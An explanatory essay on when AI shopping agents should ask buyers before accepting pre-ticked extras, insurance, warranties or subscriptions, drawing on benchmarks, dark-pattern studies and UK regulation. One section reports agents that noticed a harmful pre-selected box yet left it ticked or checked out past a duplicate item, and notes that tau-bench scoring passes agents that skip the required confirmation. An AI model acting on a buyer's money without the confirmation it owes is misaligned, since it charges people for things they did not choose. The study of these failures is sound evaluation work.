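SusBench did supply replies, but they could make asking look worse than it is. Guo and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's agent often requested confirmation, so they had another model answer for the user, and it approved every request for permission. An agent that asked "May I add the protection plan?" could therefore have received approval for a plan the user did not want. One sample task, a pizza order, also requires the agent to keep all other options at their defaults. If the shop had pre-selected an extra, an agent that kept it would arguably have been following instructions.

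Ersoy and colleagues acknowledge the problem with cookies, which some people accept because they want a site to work better. They call for research on when an agent should hand control back to the user.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) comes closer to what a buyer needs. Each of its 192 situations has a hidden record of the correct option and any questions the agent must ask. Accepting a pre-ticked extra is correct only if that particular user wants it. In a quarter of the situations, the agent's memory shows that the user always buys the extra, so an agent that unticks every box would fail those users.

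The Lisbon page could become a test of this kind if the same agent booked for three buyers. The first says nothing about seats, the second has given a standing instruction to book an aisle seat under €15, and the third has told the agent to ask before adding anything. To pass, the agent would have to remove the €11 seat for the first buyer, keep it for the second if it is on the aisle, and ask the third about it before paying.

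## When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent should ask about an extra when interrupting the buyer would, on average, do less harm than either buying the extra without asking or leaving it out. On the Lisbon page, the agent should ask about the flexible fare, but it should ask about the seat reservation only if it is already writing to the buyer about something else.

### A rule for asking

The agent needs four estimates for each extra:

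- *p*, the chance that the buyer wants it;
- *b*, what a buyer who wants it gains after paying for it;
- *h*, what a buyer who doesn't want it loses by paying for it;
- *c*, what an interruption costs the buyer.

Declining scores zero, because nothing is added and nobody is disturbed. The other two responses score:

choose = *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

ask = *p* × *b* − *c*

If the agent asks, the buyer gets the extra only if they want it, so the second formula does not include *h*. But asking interrupts the buyer whatever the answer is, which lowers the score for asking. The agent chooses the response with the highest score.

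In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated how likely the user was to want help scheduling a meeting. The program did nothing when that likelihood was low, went ahead when it was high, and asked the user when it was in between.

The table applies the rule to three items from the Lisbon booking, with an interruption costing €2. All the numbers are invented.

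| Item | *p* | *b* | *h* | Decline | Choose | Ask | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin bag | 0.99 | €36 | €24 | €0 | €35.40 | €33.64 | Choose |
| Seat reservation | 0.3 | €5 | €11 | €0 | −€6.20 | −€0.50 | Decline |
| Flexible fare | 0.4 | €40 | €28 | €0 | −€0.80 | €14.00 | Ask |

The cabin bag shows how the rule treats a clear instruction, although it isn't an incidental decision. The remaining 1% is the chance that the agent misread the message. Asking the user to confirm the bag would cost €2 to avoid an average loss of 24 cents.

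A buyer who wants the seat would pay up to €16 for it, €5 more than the airline charges. Only three in ten buyers want it, so declining costs the average buyer €1.50, which is less than the cost of asking.

Accepting and declining the flexible fare score almost the same, but a wrong guess is expensive either way. A buyer who needs the flexibility loses €40 of value if the agent declines, and a buyer who doesn't need it wastes €28 if the agent accepts.

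Most of the €2 pays for the interruption itself, since the buyer has to stop what they are doing, open the message and remember the trip. Once the agent is going to ask about the flexible fare anyway, one more line about the seat might cost only €0.50 of reading. At that price, asking about the seat scores 0.3 × 5 − 0.50 = €1, so the seat belongs in the message:

"Your flight and bag come to €158. Do you want to add a changeable ticket (€28) or a reserved seat (€11)? If I don't hear from you by 6 pm, I'll book without them."

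Each line still has to be worth its 50 cents. The buyer would be more likely to skim a long question that lists everything the airline sells.

### How wrong can the estimates be?

An agent will rarely know these numbers well. It can't get *p* from a pre-ticked box, since the airline ticks the box for everyone. A provider could estimate *p* from its users' answers to a neutral question from the agent, but the value of a flexible ticket to a particular buyer would still be a guess.

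Fortunately, the best response often stays the same over a wide range of guesses. Asking is best whenever *p* lies between *c*/*b* and 1 − *c*/*h*:

| Item | Estimate of *p* | Ask at €2 if *p* is between | Ask at €0.50 if *p* is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin bag | 99% | 6% and 92% | 1% and 98% |
| Seat reservation | 30% | 40% and 82% | 10% and 95% |
| Flexible fare | 40% | 5% and 93% | 1% and 98% |

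An estimate of 40% for the flexible fare is probably too high for someone who asked for the cheapest flight. That error alone wouldn't change the decision to ask, because at 10% asking would still score €2 and beat the alternatives. But if the gain were also lower than estimated, at €15, the score would fall to −€0.50 and the agent should decline the fare.

The seat is closer to the boundary, but a small error in the estimated chance would cost the buyer little. If the true chance were 45%, declining the seat instead of asking would lose the buyer only 25 cents.

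The inconvenience of an interruption varies more than a fixed cost of €2 suggests. A question sent seconds after the buyer gives the instruction is little trouble, because they still have the phone in their hand. Two hours later, it may arrive during a meeting. Waiting for a reply also adds €1 to the expected cost if there is a one-in-twenty chance that the fare rises by €20 in the meantime. So an agent that expects to be offered a flexible fare would do better to ask at the start whether the dates might change.

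Buyers also ignore messages. Asking is still better than declining the flexible fare as long as the buyer answers at least one in eight of these messages, because 0.125 × €16 covers the €2 cost of the interruption. This holds only if the agent books without the fare when the buyer doesn't reply.

### Decisions the rule should not settle

Some decisions should not depend on this calculation, however confident the agent is about *p*.

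The clearest case for asking is a declaration of fact. A checkout may require the traveller to confirm that they are over 18, live in a certain country or have no existing medical condition. Even if the agent has good evidence, it could be wrong, and the buyer would then have made a false statement to a company. No estimate on the checkout page covers the consequences of that. The agent should repeat only facts that the buyer has supplied for that purpose and ask about the rest.

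An agent should let the buyer decide whether to accept credit, even when the offer is three interest-free instalments and might look like pure gain in a comparison of totals. Credit creates a debt, and the agent usually can't see the buyer's other debts or next month's income.

Legal consents, such as permission to pass data to advertisers, depend on a person having agreed, so even an accurate prediction that the buyer would agree is not enough.

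An agent can't judge what a donation is worth to the buyer. Much of the point of donating is that the donor decides to give, so an agent that donates without asking is giving away someone else's money, even if it correctly predicts that the buyer would have agreed.

The agent needs to ask about an extra only when the purchase can't continue without an answer or when the buyer has shown some interest in it. Otherwise it can leave the extra out without asking, as with the €2 donation and the advertising consent, since the flight can be booked without them.

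### What happens when a person supervises?

The rule assumes that buyers answer the agent's questions correctly. The best evidence on whether they do is in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studied agents alone, people alone and people supervising an agent.

Researchers built 16 websites modelled on shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern, and first tested six agents on them. Four were general language models connected to a browser. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were products built to operate a computer. On the site with a harmful pre-selected setting, all four general models left the setting on, while both products stopped and asked the user.

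Agents did not always stop when they noticed a problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both mentioned the ticked box in their reasoning but left it ticked. One wrote that the box "is already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one." On another site, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw a duplicate item in the basket and checked out anyway. Tang and colleagues attribute the two products' caution to a policy that makes them ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. An explicit rule about when to ask therefore seems more reliable than depending on an agent to become suspicious.

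In the second part, 22 people did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. The supervisors watched recordings of Operator at work. If they let the video play, that counted as approval, and they could skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Nobody had told them that the study was about dark patterns. These are the results for the six dark patterns that people working alone avoided least often, plus the one most like an airline's sneaked extra:

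| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised or buried information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Harmful pre-selected setting | 33% | 80% |
| Registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Misleading option that leads elsewhere | 70% | 92% |
| Extra item added to the basket | 70% | 100% |

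Supervision raised avoidance for ten of the 16 dark patterns and lowered it for two. Everyone avoided the other four in both conditions, although the paper's text includes them in its count of 14 improvements. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a result by about nine percentage points. The fall from 40% to 25% could easily be chance, but the rise from 33% to 80% on pre-selected settings is harder to explain that way.

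The gains partly reflect how the study defined success. Supervisors often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms, and the study counted this as avoiding the dark pattern even if they hadn't noticed it. By that measure, a Lisbon buyer who cancelled the whole booking would have avoided the €11 seat, even though they would have no flight.

The comparison also suggests that asking for confirmation may not protect the user. When Operator worked alone, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors avoided those same five least often, though they may just have been the hardest to spot. If an agent pauses on the right page but the person approves the wrong thing, the pause does little more than make that person responsible.

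Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone, and several looked only at the product the agent had picked. Thirteen of the 22 people had to guess why the agent had chosen something. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the web page, and they often missed what the agent did.

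Some of these problems come from watching an agent live, which few buyers will do for a €158 flight. A message with two priced options avoids the split screen but still narrows the buyer's attention, because the buyer sees only what the agent chose to include. The agent should briefly say what it left out, as in "I removed insurance, a donation and a membership that the airline had ticked." This also lets a buyer who wanted insurance say so before the payment is made.

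The participants mostly wanted to hand over form-filling and keep decisions about money. Operator asked before placing an order, but some participants were frustrated when it picked one of several suitable products without consulting them. One wanted to see the top three choices and decide. *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout* (Tarre, 2026) reports similar reluctance in a larger survey of 1,000 Australian online shoppers, in which 63% were interested in trying an AI shopping agent but only 4% wanted AI help at the point of payment. PayPal Australia and Commerce, a company that makes software for online shops, published the survey, and neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate shoppers' reluctance.

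### Approval fatigue

People who see many requests for approval start to agree without reading them. This approval fatigue makes every later question less useful, including the important ones.

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked past 70% of the warnings about a site's security certificate, while Firefox users clicked past 33%. Chrome users probably saw the same warning more often, because Firefox could permanently remember a user's decision about a site and Chrome could not. Fatigue from repeated warnings may explain part of the gap, but the warnings also differed in other ways.

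The rule can take careless approval into account. Let *a* be the chance that a buyer who doesn't want the extra approves it anyway:

ask = *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a* × *h* − *c*

The flexible fare's score barely falls when buyers say yes by reflex. Even if half of the buyers who don't want the fare did so, asking would still score €5.60. The seat's score is much more sensitive. It was €1 in the combined message, and it falls to zero once about 13% of uninterested buyers accept the seat without thinking. So adding an extra to the combined message may do harm if its score is only just above zero.

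The largest button should be labeled "Book as requested, €158", and adding the seat or the flexible fare should take a separate tap, so that someone who approves without reading gets only what they asked for. If the prompt is instead "Approve this order: €190?", the same person buys four unwanted extras.

The UK government's analysis, *Agentic AI and consumers*, says that people who delegate for long enough may get worse at noticing an agent's mistakes, and it recommends clear boundaries, prompts and ways to override the agent. This is a reason to keep some questions even when an agent is usually right. But adding more questions could make the problem worse, because a person who has approved the last 50 purchases unchanged has little reason to check the next one.

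### What do providers ask buyers to confirm?

OpenAI has the most explicit current rule, which requires the user's approval and a security check for each purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Users review the items, see the total, choose a card and approve with something like a fingerprint, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). OpenAI kept this arrangement when it extended the wallet to eligible American subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026).

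This is a different product from Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched in autumn 2025. The company "quickly pivoted away" from that feature, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

Other large providers adopted similar rules when they launched their shopping features in 2025. Anthropic said its browser agent would ask before high-risk actions, including purchases. Google's agent for buying tracked products asked the shopper to confirm the purchase and delivery details. Amazon's "Buy for Me", which purchases from other shops' websites, showed customers the delivery address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method before they confirmed. Amazon introduced an exception that November, allowing its assistant to buy a product automatically once the price fell to a target the customer had set.

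This kind of confirmation reliably stops an agent from buying something without the buyer's knowledge, but whether it stops unwanted extras depends on what counts as an "item". A screen that showed only "Return flight to Lisbon with cabin bag, €190" would hide all four ticked extras. A useful screen would mark the insurance, seat and donation as additions to the request and list the membership on its own line, with the €59.99 charge and its due date.

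The agent should do this comparison before the screen appears, so that the list of additions is normally empty. A final review is still useful because the agent may make mistakes that no rule about extras would catch, such as booking the wrong dates. On ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks based on more than ten million anonymised interactions, the most advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of the time, according to a TechCrunch report cited by 凤凰网.

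An agent may not follow a confirmation rule it has been given, and a high score on a well-known benchmark is weak evidence that it does. In tau-bench, which the software company Sierra released in 2024, an agent handles bookings for a simulated airline. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it, and to ask whether a customer wants travel insurance. But the scoring mainly compares the final bookings with the correct ones, so an agent that books the right flight without waiting for the yes can still pass.

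Providers also have their agents ask for approval before actions other than spending. OpenAI says that ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation before "high-impact actions" and requires the user to watch it on certain sites. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the assistant notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy but starts a refund request only after the user approves. Although almost everyone wants $300 back, the agent has a good reason to ask, because the request makes a claim to the shop in the buyer's name.

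Buyers may not always have to approve every purchase. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. If routine purchases stop requiring a final confirmation, the agent's handling of extras will matter more, because the buyer may not see a later screen where they could catch a mistake.

### Standing instructions

A standing instruction lets the agent ask once and reuse the answer. Asking only about the seat on the Lisbon flight costs €2 and gains the average buyer €1.50, so it isn't worthwhile. Asking "Do you generally want a reserved seat at around this price?" also costs €2, but it is worthwhile for anyone who will take at least two similar flights. Over ten flights, it gains an average of €15, assuming the buyer's taste doesn't change.

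Good instructions specify the extra, a maximum price and the situations they cover. "Reserve an aisle seat if it costs less than €15" is enough for an agent to decide on the Lisbon seat if it is on the aisle. An agent should not treat "I like to be comfortable" as permission to buy extras, because it could then spend a lot on seats, lounge access and a larger hotel room.

A buyer can also set a separate limit on extras. If the buyer adds "spend nothing on extras unless I ask", the agent has to remove the insurance, seat and donation, even though they fit under the €200 cap on the whole purchase. The instruction should also cover later charges, or it will still allow the free membership.

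Sellers can find out the price limits that agents use. If an airline learned that many agents accept any aisle seat below €15, it could raise an €11 seat to €14.99 and lose none of those sales. The agent should keep the limit private and tell the buyer what it paid, so that the buyer can notice if prices gradually rise.

Agents can also infer preferences from past purchases, which spares the buyer from writing instructions but is riskier. Suppose an agent left a pre-ticked seat in three earlier bookings and the buyer never complained. Its memory now shows someone who always buys a seat, although the airline selected it each time and the buyer may not have noticed. An agent should count only extras that the buyer requested or agreed to when asked. Even then, it could check the pattern once before relying on it: "You've added an aisle seat on your last three flights. Should I do that whenever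 it costs less than €15?"

Preferences go out of date too. A buyer who wanted an aisle seat during a pregnancy, or refundable tickets while waiting for a visa, may forget to cancel the instruction afterward. Asking about every instruction at every checkout would bring back the interruptions that the instructions were meant to prevent. A short line in the agent's purchase report is less disruptive: "I reserved an aisle seat for €11, following your instruction from March." The buyer can change the instruction from that message, after paying for one unnecessary seat rather than a year of them.

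## Should an agent buy insurance or a warranty nobody asked for?

If the buyer has left no instruction about insurance, an agent should normally leave it out of the order, tell the buyer so, and say how long they have to get cover elsewhere. Insurance and warranties sold at the checkout often pay back little of what customers spend on them. But wrongly declining insurance can do more harm than wrongly declining an extra such as a seat, which affects only comfort, because a buyer without medical cover could face a hospital bill of tens of thousands of euros.

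### Why is checkout cover often poor value?

A shop that sells insurance at the checkout has little competition, because the customer has already picked a phone or a flight and would have to interrupt the purchase to compare policies. The shop usually buys the cover from an insurer and sets its own retail price. If the insurer charges £25 and the shop charges £100, customers as a group can get back at most a quarter of their money in claims.

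The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates insurance sales in the UK. The FCA's *General insurance add-ons* (2014) examined five kinds of cover and calculated claims ratios for four of them. A claims ratio is the share of customers' payments that insurers pay out in claims.

| Cover, 2008 to 2012 | Sold as an add-on | Sold on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accident | Under 9% | 15% |
| GAP (tops up the payout on a written-off car) | 10% | No figure |
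| Home emergency | 25% | 28% |
| Travel | 52% | 42% |

For comparison, the average across all personal insurance in 2012 was 64%, calculated slightly differently. Travel insurance did much better than the other add-ons, probably because people buy it often and can find it on price comparison sites. Insurers didn't make large profits on most of the products, but some of the companies that sold the add-ons did.

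An insurer can have a low claims ratio without overcharging, since premiums also pay for handling claims and some customers value the peace of mind. But ratios are also low partly because customers forget about the policy. Three to four months after buying, 19% of add-on customers did not know they had the insurance, compared with 9% of those who had bought it separately. One large insurer told the FCA that customers claimed least often on policies sold with a pre-ticked box. An agent that buys insurance without telling the buyer therefore wastes most of the policy's value, because people do not claim on insurance they do not know they have.

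In *How does selling insurance as an add-on affect consumer decisions?*, Iscenko, Duke and colleagues (2014) ran an online experiment with 1,514 people to test whether the timing of an insurance offer changes what people buy. Participants shopped for five products, including a boiler, a tablet and a holiday. They were told the size and probability of a possible loss on each product and could buy insurance against it. Insurance prices ranged from 0.9 to five times the average loss, and participants kept more real money if they chose well. They had to wait five seconds to see another offer, and longer for each one after that.

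One group saw the insurance price beside the product from the start, while another saw it only after choosing the product. Among those who bought insurance, 17% of the first group took the first offer they saw, compared with 65% of the second. The second group also paid an average of £102 for cover worth about £41, compared with £89 in the first group. When offers cost more than 4.5 times the average loss, people who saw the price early accepted 5% of them, and people who saw it late accepted 23%.

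In the experiment, only 7% of insurance buyers took the first offer when the checkout also let them search for separate policies. When seeing the alternatives took one extra click, 14% did. A shopping agent can make that click with almost no effort, so it could protect buyers from accepting the first offer without seeing the alternatives. But the participants were comparing identical cover, and real policies have different exclusions and limits. An agent that picked the cheapest policy could buy one that excludes the thing most likely to go wrong.

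### The ban on opt-out selling and the latest figures

The FCA's study included figures from an insurer that sold legal expenses cover under two brands. About 80% of customers had the cover under the brand that pre-selected it, compared with about 40% under the brand that left customers to add it. The FCA's *General Insurance Add-Ons Market Study* (2015) set out a ban on such pre-selection from 1 April 2016. Some respondents to the proposal argued that drivers ought to have legal cover. The regulator refused to exempt it because the product can be complex and it wanted customers to decide actively. An agent provider that believes its users should be insured could make the same argument for adding cover automatically, but the regulator's reasons for refusing would apply there too.

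The ban covers extras sold with a financial product, such as legal cover added to car insurance. For add-ons to other purchases, the FCA's *ICOBS 6A Product specific rules* refers firms to the similar ban in the Consumer Contracts Regulations. This suggests that the FCA thinks those regulations can apply to insurance sold with a flight, as the ebookers judgment held for the rules on air fares. That gives a UK buyer a better argument for recovering the €19 premium.

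Since 2015, a stricter rule has required car dealers to give customers information about GAP insurance and then wait at least two clear days before selling it, or until the next day if the customer asks to go ahead. The delay gives people time to compare, but it did not make the product good value. In 2022, GAP insurers paid out only 7% of premiums, and the FCA later got firms to pause sales until they could show that customers received fair value.

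The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2025* shows that travel insurers paid out 44% to 48% of premiums that year, compared with 31% to 37% in 2024. These figures cover annual policies and single-trip policies sold on their own, so they may not match what an airline sells. The share for gadget insurance fell from 42% to 36%. Recamara's *FCA data reveals deep divide in insurance product value* reports that personal accident add-ons paid out 23% in 2024. The FCA warns consumers not to use its data to choose a policy. An agent should not either, because an average for travel insurance does not show whether a particular airline's policy would cover a particular buyer.

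### How do people misjudge warranties?

An extended warranty is insurance against a product breaking down. In *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, Abito and Salant (2018) studied purchases by almost 20,000 households at a large American electronics retailer between 1998 and 2004. About one in four television buyers bought a warranty. On average they paid $90 or more to insure against a 7% chance of losing at most $400, an average loss of no more than $28.

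Abito and Salant estimated that ordinary caution explained very little of this. Buyers behaved as though a 5% chance of failure were 13%. In an experiment, about 1,000 other people guessed 14% on average, when the real rate was about 5%. Telling people the real rate roughly halved the median amount they would pay for a warranty. In the researchers' market model, correcting these beliefs reduced warranty sales and profits by more than 90%, but the price by only 4%. Knowing the failure rate would therefore help most buyers more than finding a cheaper warranty.

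Abito and Salant discuss a theory that customers are surprised when a salesperson reminds them that televisions can break, and then overreact. An agent that asked "Do you want to protect your new television?" could have the same effect. A more useful question would include the price, the chance of a breakdown and the likely repair bill.

*How do people value extended warranties?* reports two field surveys in which people greatly overestimated both the chance and the cost of a breakdown. But the best predictor of buying was the peace of mind they expected, so more accurate estimates will not change every buyer's mind. Peace of mind is a real benefit for a buyer who worries about breakdowns, but an agent cannot provide it by secretly buying a warranty for someone who was not worried.

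Warranties can also duplicate legal rights. For at least two years after delivery, EU sellers are responsible for faults that existed when the goods were delivered. The law presumes that a fault that appears in the first year was there from the start. In most of the UK, customers can claim for up to six years, but after six months they generally have to prove that the fault existed at delivery. The US has no comparable national minimum period, so customers rely on state law and the manufacturer's warranty.

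Suppose an EU shop offers a three-year warranty on a washing machine for €90, and each year there is a 3% chance of a €400 repair. The average repair cost is €12 a year, or €36 over three years. The legal guarantee should cover most faults in the first year and may cover them in the second, depending on what the buyer can prove. That leaves an average of €12 to €24 in repairs for the warranty to cover. The warranty would be worth more if it also covered accidental damage, which the legal guarantee does not.

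### What is the €19 travel policy worth?

Suppose the airline's policy refunds the €158 if the Lisbon buyer has to cancel, and the chance of that is 3%. The average payout is 0.03 × 158 = €4.74, a quarter of the premium. The chance would have to be above 12% for the cancellation cover alone to justify the price. With a €50 excess (the part of a claim the customer pays), the average payout would fall to €3.24. Insurers also reject some claims, about one in six or seven for UK travel insurance in 2025.

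But travel policies usually cover medical treatment too, and the average loss can be a misleading guide to what that cover is worth. A buyer can absorb the loss of €158, but a €40,000 hospital bill could take most of someone's savings, so it may be sensible to pay well above the average loss to insure against it.

Economists often model this by assuming that losing half of what one has hurts equally at any level of wealth. In that model, someone with savings *W* who faces a small chance *p* of losing *L* would pay at most about:

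*p* × *W* × ln(*W* / (*W* − *L*))

The table uses this formula for a buyer with €50,000 in savings. The probabilities are invented.

| Possible loss | Chance | Average loss | Most the buyer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| €158 ticket | 3% | €4.74 | €4.75 |
| €40,000 medical bill | 1 in 5,000 | €8.00 | €16 |
| €49,000 medical bill | 1 in 5,000 | €9.80 | €39 |

Caution adds one cent to the value of insuring the ticket. It doubles the value of insuring against a €40,000 bill and quadruples the value of insuring against a bill that would take nearly everything the buyer has. On these numbers, a €19 policy that covered both cancellation and a €40,000 bill would be worth about €21, so buying it would be reasonable, but an agent that valued only the cancellation cover would have rejected it.

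The risk might be much smaller for this buyer. UK residents with a free Global Health Insurance Card can get medically necessary state treatment in Portugal on the same terms as people who live there, but the card does not pay for private care or a medical flight home. The potential bill would be far higher for a trip to the United States.

### What can the agent not see?

The agent can read the price and perhaps the policy terms, but the value of the cover depends on facts about the buyer that the airline's page does not contain:

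- **Existing cover.** The buyer may have an annual travel policy, or insurance through a bank account or credit card. A second policy rarely pays for the same loss twice. In the FCA's survey, 64% of add-on customers had not considered whether they were already covered.
- **Health.** A policy may exclude a condition the buyer already has, or charge much more for it. Someone with a serious condition may need a specialist insurer.
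- **The value of the trip.** If the buyer has also booked a non-refundable hotel for €1,200, the same 3% chance of cancelling means an average loss of €40.74. But a policy sold with a flight may cover only the flight.
- **Savings.** A bill that would ruin one buyer may be a bearable expense for another.

An agent with access to the buyer's email might find an annual travel policy, but it would still have to check the expiry date, the destinations covered and the exclusions. It should not go through medical messages to fill in a health form, because the buyer can answer more accurately and decide what to disclose.

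### What must the seller find out first?

Under the EU's Insurance Distribution Directive (2016), insurance sellers must consider a customer's "demands and needs", meaning what cover the customer wants and what their situation requires. The directive exempts some companies that sell low-cost insurance alongside another product, as an airline might, but the insurer or broker behind the policy must then make sure someone considers the customer's needs. The same duty applies to insurance sold in a package with other goods, according to the text published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor.

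The UK has kept this rule. The FCA's *ICOBS 5 Identifying client needs and advising* requires a firm to use information from the customer to specify their demands and needs, and to propose only policies consistent with them. This applies even if the firm gives no advice and the policy is sold with something else. The FCA advises firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that customers buy only policies under which they can claim. Another UK rule generally requires a company that packages insurance with other goods to offer those goods without it, so declining the €19 policy should not stop the buyer from getting the flight.

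The check can be minimal. When the seller makes no recommendation, the FCA accepts a general statement that the product suits people who want a certain kind of cover. The airline might show one sentence and a box saying "This policy meets my needs." If an agent ticks that box without information from the buyer, the seller has a record of a check even though nobody has compared the policy with the buyer's situation.

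A wrong answer can also make the insurance useless. The UK's *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012* requires consumers to take reasonable care not to give an insurer false information. An insurer that would have acted differently had it known the truth has several remedies:

1. If the false answer was deliberate or reckless, it can cancel the policy from the start, refuse every claim and usually keep the premium. An answer is reckless if the customer "did not care" whether it was true or whether it mattered to the insurer.
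2. If the answer was only careless but the insurer would have refused to sell the policy, it can refuse all claims but must return the premium.
3. If it would have charged more, it can reduce the payout in proportion.

Suppose the agent tells the insurer that the Lisbon buyer has no medical conditions, but the buyer has asthma. The insurer charges €19, when it would have charged €38 had it known. If the mistake was careless, the insurer only has to pay half of a claim, so the buyer would have to pay €20,000 of a €40,000 hospital bill.

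It is unclear whether a buyer who lets software answer a health question is careless or reckless, though the insurer has the burden of proving recklessness. The Act normally presumes that an agent who arranges a policy acts for the consumer, but selling this type of cover from only one insurer can indicate that the agent acts for the insurer. Software is not a legal agent, but if a court treated the software's provider as one, an exclusive deal with an insurer could help the buyer.

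### Three policies for an agent

An agent provider could choose one of three simple policies for insurance and warranties. They give different results for different buyers:

| Buyer | Always decline | Decline, report and give a date | Ask before paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has suitable cover | Right | Right | Right, if the buyer remembers it |
| Has no cover and wants some | Wrong | Right, if the buyer acts in time | Right, though the price may be high |
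| Wants cover sold only at the checkout | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Needs proof of cover for a visa | Wrong | Right, if the date is early enough | Right, if the policy qualifies |

Always declining is easy to understand and hard for a seller to exploit. The agent never makes a false declaration or buys duplicate cover. This rule will suit nearly everyone when the offer is personal accident insurance that returns 9% of its price, or a warranty that mostly repeats the buyer's legal rights. Its weakness is that the buyer may not know an offer was declined. Someone who normally sees an insurance offer when booking a flight may assume that the agent has dealt with it, and learn that they are uninsured only when they need hospital treatment.

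A report with a date corrects that assumption and gives the buyer time to compare policies. For the Lisbon flight, the agent could write:

"I left out the airline's €19 travel insurance. You can buy cover elsewhere until you leave on 12 May, but you won't be protected if you have to cancel before you buy it. You may want to check first whether your bank account or card already covers you."

Waiting leaves a gap in the cancellation cover, but the gap costs little on a cheap ticket. If the flight is 60 days away and the 3% risk is spread evenly over that time, a week without cover costs the buyer 55 cents on average. The agent has to give the right deadline for buying, though, which can come long before departure. Some American travel policies cover existing medical conditions only if the customer buys within two or three weeks of first paying for the trip. Shops and manufacturers often let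 customers add a warranty later too, but an agent should check this before promising it.

The agent's report also helps only if the buyer acts on it. GAP insurance stayed poor value despite its waiting period, so extra time does not guarantee that people will shop around. But if the Lisbon buyer ignores the message, the ticket is still valid and no one has paid €19 for a policy the buyer may not need.

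It is best for the agent to ask the buyer before paying when the buyer could lose something by waiting. Some ticket sellers offer refund protection only during the booking, so a buyer who hears about it later can no longer add it. A van rental contract may require damage cover, and the buyer may have to choose between the rental company's policy and one they already hold. Travellers applying for a short-stay visa for Portugal must show medical insurance of at least €30,000 that also covers the cost of getting them home, and the airline's policy may not meet those conditions.

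For the Lisbon booking, declining the insurance with a dated report is the best starting point. The agent is already writing to the buyer about the flexible fare, so it can include the insurance note in the same message, before payment. If it knows that the buyer needs a visa, has an expensive hotel booking or cannot get the same cover later, it should instead ask whether to buy the insurance.

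## Should an agent accept a free trial or a subscription?

An agent should normally decline a free trial or subscription that the buyer did not ask for. A passenger who forgets about the Lisbon membership is very profitable for the airline, because they pay €59.99 a year and use none of the benefits.

A limit on today's total doesn't count the membership, because its first charge comes 30 days later. A better limit would count every charge that the order can trigger over the next year without further approval from the buyer. By that measure, the fare, bag and membership cost €217.99, which is over the buyer's €200 limit. A "free" trial of a service at €9.99 a month would count as almost €120.

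### How much do sellers earn from inertia?

People who keep paying for a subscription may like it, or they may have forgotten it. To tell the two groups apart, *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) examines what happens when a bank replaces a subscriber's payment card, using a card network's records of about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services. The subscriber usually has to give the seller the new card details, so a subscription that would otherwise renew automatically ends if they do nothing.

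These services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement. Some people might have moved the subscription to another card, but spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to normal on the same accounts, which suggests that most people were still using the replacement card. Some people also lost a service they wanted: about a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months later started again.

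Einav and colleagues then estimated how much more the services earn because subscribers don't leave as soon as a subscription is no longer worth its price. The average increase in revenue is 87% if people stay because they forget, and 120% if they stay because cancelling is a hassle. In the forgetting model, the increase is 14% for one service and 230% for another. The second service's average subscription would shrink from 14.2 months to 3.9 if everyone paid attention.

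The card data cannot show which cause matters more, though Einav and colleagues suspect it is forgetting. An agent could help with either. A well-timed reminder is enough for a forgetful buyer, but the agent would have to go through the cancellation process for a buyer who dreads it.

Sellers can also design a trial to profit from customers who forget to cancel. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025) presents a model in which a trial's length mainly affects how attentive customers are to the deadline, and the seller earns "inattentive revenue" from those who miss it.

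### Do people expect to forget?

Einav and colleagues studied people who had already subscribed. Other people may not subscribe because they know they would never get round to cancelling. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) tested this on 1.39 million people who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper in 2018. Each person was randomly offered either a trial that would automatically become a paid subscription or one that would end by itself. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were either free or cost €0.99.

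When a newspaper's trial offer renewed automatically, 35% fewer people subscribed during the trial period. Those who did sign up tended to stay, so for several months the newspaper had more active subscriptions among readers offered automatic renewal. But over the whole period, through 20 months after the trial, 23% fewer of these readers ever subscribed. More than half of the people who stayed on after an automatically renewing trial did not open the website in the next two weeks.

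Miller and colleagues estimate that 46% of readers are inert, meaning that in any month they have an 85% chance of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer want. At that rate, an inert reader who wanted to leave when the trial ended would make between five and six unwanted payments on average, or about €175 at the newspaper's prices. The newspaper accepted cancellations only by phone, letter, email or a contact page.

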